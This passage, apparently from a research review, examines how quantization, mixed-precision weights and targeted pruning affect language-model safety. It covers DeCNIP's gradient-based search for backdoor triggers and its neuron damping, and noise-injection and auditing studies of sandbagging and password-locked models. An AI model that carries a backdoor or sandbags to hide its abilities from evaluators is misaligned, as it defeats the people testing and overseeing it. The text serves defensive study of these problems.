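The new loss function recovered about half of the drop OSTQuant had caused on Llama-3.1, most of the small drop on Llama 2, and a tenth of the drop on Qwen2. Average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks rose by 0.2 points for Llama-3.1 and fell by 1.1 for Llama 2 and 0.6 for Qwen2. The optimisation took 26 minutes for Llama 2 on a data-centre GPU, compared with 22 for OSTQuant. The safety gains are modest, and choosing the safe answer in a test is only indirect evidence that a model will refuse a harmful request.

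The selectivity comes from comparing the two reference models, but the comparison doesn't isolate refusal, because alignment training also changes a model's style and how well it follows instructions. On Wikipedia text, many of the differences between the models probably have little to do with safety. The loss would also protect any undesirable behaviour learned in the same training, such as a backdoor, at least where that behaviour affected predictions on the calibration text.

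### Storing safety weights more precisely

Al Hakim and colleagues protect individual weights. For each weight $\theta$, they calculate

$$\mathrm{SafeScore}(\theta) = I_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \beta\, I_{\text{gen}}(\theta),$$

where $I$ is the average squared gradient of the loss, a measure of how much a small change in the weight would matter. They calculate $I_{\text{safe}}$ on harmful requests from AdvBench and $I_{\text{gen}}$ on ordinary instructions, and $\beta$ sets the balance. They add a similar score for fairness, calculated from pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. The highest-scoring weights stay at 16 bits and the rest go to 4 bits. Al Hakim and colleagues report that this reduces the damage to safety and fairness without retraining.

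The method can keep only a limited number of weights at 16 bits, and the examples determine which ones. With different examples, the same number of 16-bit weights could preserve French grammar or a backdoor.

Subtracting general importance can leave weights that matter for safety unprotected. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, and one weight scores 4 for safety and 1 for general ability, while another scores 6 and 5.5. Their final scores are 3 and 0.5, so the method may keep the first at 16 bits and round the second, even though the second matters more for safety. Excluding generally useful weights made sense for Wei and colleagues, who wanted to delete refusals without damaging anything else. It makes less sense when the aim is to protect safety, because a weight that matters for both safety and general ability is worth keeping precise.

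### Weakening the neurons behind a backdoor

The methods described so far protect or restore wanted behaviour. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents DeCNIP, which instead prunes a model to try to remove backdoors that make it answer harmful requests. DeCNIP first tries to find a working trigger, whereas Liu and colleagues' pruning looked for neurons that stay idle on clean inputs.

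The search starts with three exclamation marks in front of a harmful request. It repeatedly uses gradients to find replacement tokens that bring the model's output closer to its output on harmless prompts. If the resulting string makes the model answer enough harmful requests, DeCNIP accepts it as a trigger.

DeCNIP then compares each neuron's average activation on triggered harmful requests with its average on ordinary inputs, which include harmless prompts and harmful ones without the trigger. For Llama-3.1-8B, it selects a neuron with positive activations if the trigger raises its average by more than 1.5 and by more than 25%. A rise from 10 to 11.8 doesn't qualify, because it is only 18%. In some parts of the layer, DeCNIP also selects neurons whose activation changes sign by a large enough amount. It then multiplies the weights of the selected neurons, about 0.1% of the total, by 0.1.

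Li and colleagues tested this on five models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using four kinds of attack. They measured the attack success rate on 712 harmful requests. The HumanEval figures are the percentage of programming problems solved, averaged over the five models.

| Defence | Attack success rate | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 52.4 |
| 4-bit quantization | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| Wanda pruning | 29.9 | 26.8 |
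| Fine-tuning on safety examples | 22.6 | 31.8 |
| DeCNIP | 2.9 | 50.8 |

The original triggers had a 2.5% success rate after DeCNIP. (The detailed results average about 3.4% for the triggers the search found, compared with 2.9% in the summary.) DeCNIP did worst on Llama 2, where one backdoor still worked on 15% of requests. In a separate test on the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, the success rate fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

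The models lost little ability overall. They kept about 97% of their HumanEval score, and their average MT-Bench score for conversation fell from 7.6 to 7.3 out of 10. One of the Qwen2.5 models had the largest MT-Bench drop, from 8.57 to 7.61.

Wanda usually removes far more weights than DeCNIP changes, yet it left ten times as much of the backdoor and halved the programming score. Changing a targeted part of the network was therefore more effective than removing more of it.

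### What the defender has to know

Li and colleagues assume that the defender has the model's weights but doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's training data. The defender still needs a good idea of what the backdoor does. The search uses 50 harmful requests and a way to judge whether the model answered them, so it wouldn't find a backdoor that inserts faulty code or changes the tone of an answer. A defender could adapt the search to find those backdoors, but would first have to suspect that the model might have one.

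The experiments also used information that a real defender wouldn't have. DeCNIP accepted a string as a trigger if its success rate exceeded 90% of the original trigger's rate, which a defender can't measure without the original trigger. Li and colleagues also took the defender's requests from JailbreakBench, the benchmark they had used to train at least two of the backdoors. The final test requests came from other benchmarks, but the search may still have been easier than against an unknown attacker.

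The strings the search found were mostly gibberish unrelated to the original triggers. Similar searches can find strings that jailbreak ordinary aligned models, so some of these strings may exploit a general weakness in the model's refusals. In a Gemma model, one of them succeeded on 57% of requests, compared with 37% for the original trigger. Since DeCNIP also stopped the original triggers, the two kinds of string probably rely on some of the same neurons. Running the search on a model without a backdoor would help show how much of the effect is specific to backdoors.

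### Damping and deletion

DeCNIP multiplies the selected weights by 0.1, which saves no memory or arithmetic, so it is closer to editing than to compression. Li and colleagues also tried other factors, including zero, which is true pruning. The table gives results for one of the four attacks, with HumanEval scores in per cent.

| Model | No change | Multiplied by 0.1 | Multiplied by 0.01 | Deleted |
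|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.9 | 47.9 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0 | 79.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.4 | 57.4 | 12.7 | 1.6 |

Deleting the selected neurons destroyed the models' programming ability, so the backdoor shared these neurons with ordinary work rather than having a separate circuit. A tenth of the neurons' usual strength was apparently enough for ordinary work, but it was too little for the backdoor to work reliably.

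The sudden drop between 0.1 and 0.01 is surprising, because both settings remove at least 90% of the weights' strength. It also matters in practice, because Li and colleagues report the setting as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. Only 0.1 is consistent with their capability results, so a replication should first check which setting was used.

### Random noise and deliberate underperformance

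A model *sandbags* when it hides its abilities during a test. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that adding random noise to the weights could raise the scores of such models. Some were instructed to underperform, and others were *password-locked*, or trained to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Noise never improved the password-locked models when the password was present. The noise is not guided by labels or a budget, so if it removes underperformance selectively, that must be because the underperformance is more fragile than the ability it hides. UNDO also adds noise in some experiments, but then repairs the model by distillation.

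*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, found a much weaker effect. The best score with noise averaged 1.094 times the original score on tasks where the models sandbagged, and 1.038 times on tasks where they performed well. A score of 50% would rise to about 55% in the first case and 52% in the second. Taking the best of several noisy scores would produce some rise by chance, and the results varied too much to identify sandbagging reliably. The researchers also knew which models were sandbagging when they ran this test. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance on the task in every sandbagging model, but it also showed the models exactly what to do.

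### A penalty on computation

None of these experiments penalised computation and then measured a hidden behaviour. The quantized models still run every layer, DeCNIP's weakened neurons still take part in every multiplication, and adding noise doesn't reduce computation.

Password-locked models would suit a direct test because the password lets researchers measure the hidden ability. Researchers could continue training a locked model on unrelated tasks with a penalty on the average number of layers it uses, which is one form of the average-case speed prior. A control model would get the same training without the penalty. The training data would exclude correct answers to the tasks on which the model underperforms, since those would directly train it to stop underperforming. If the penalised model stopped underperforming and the control didn't, the penalty would be the likely cause.

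Taylor and colleagues point out, however, that their locked models learned directly when and how to underperform, whereas a real sandbagger might have to reason about it each time. Underperformance learned this way may use so little computation that the penalty barely affects it. A fair test would need a model that has to work out, from clues in the prompt, whether underperforming serves its goal.
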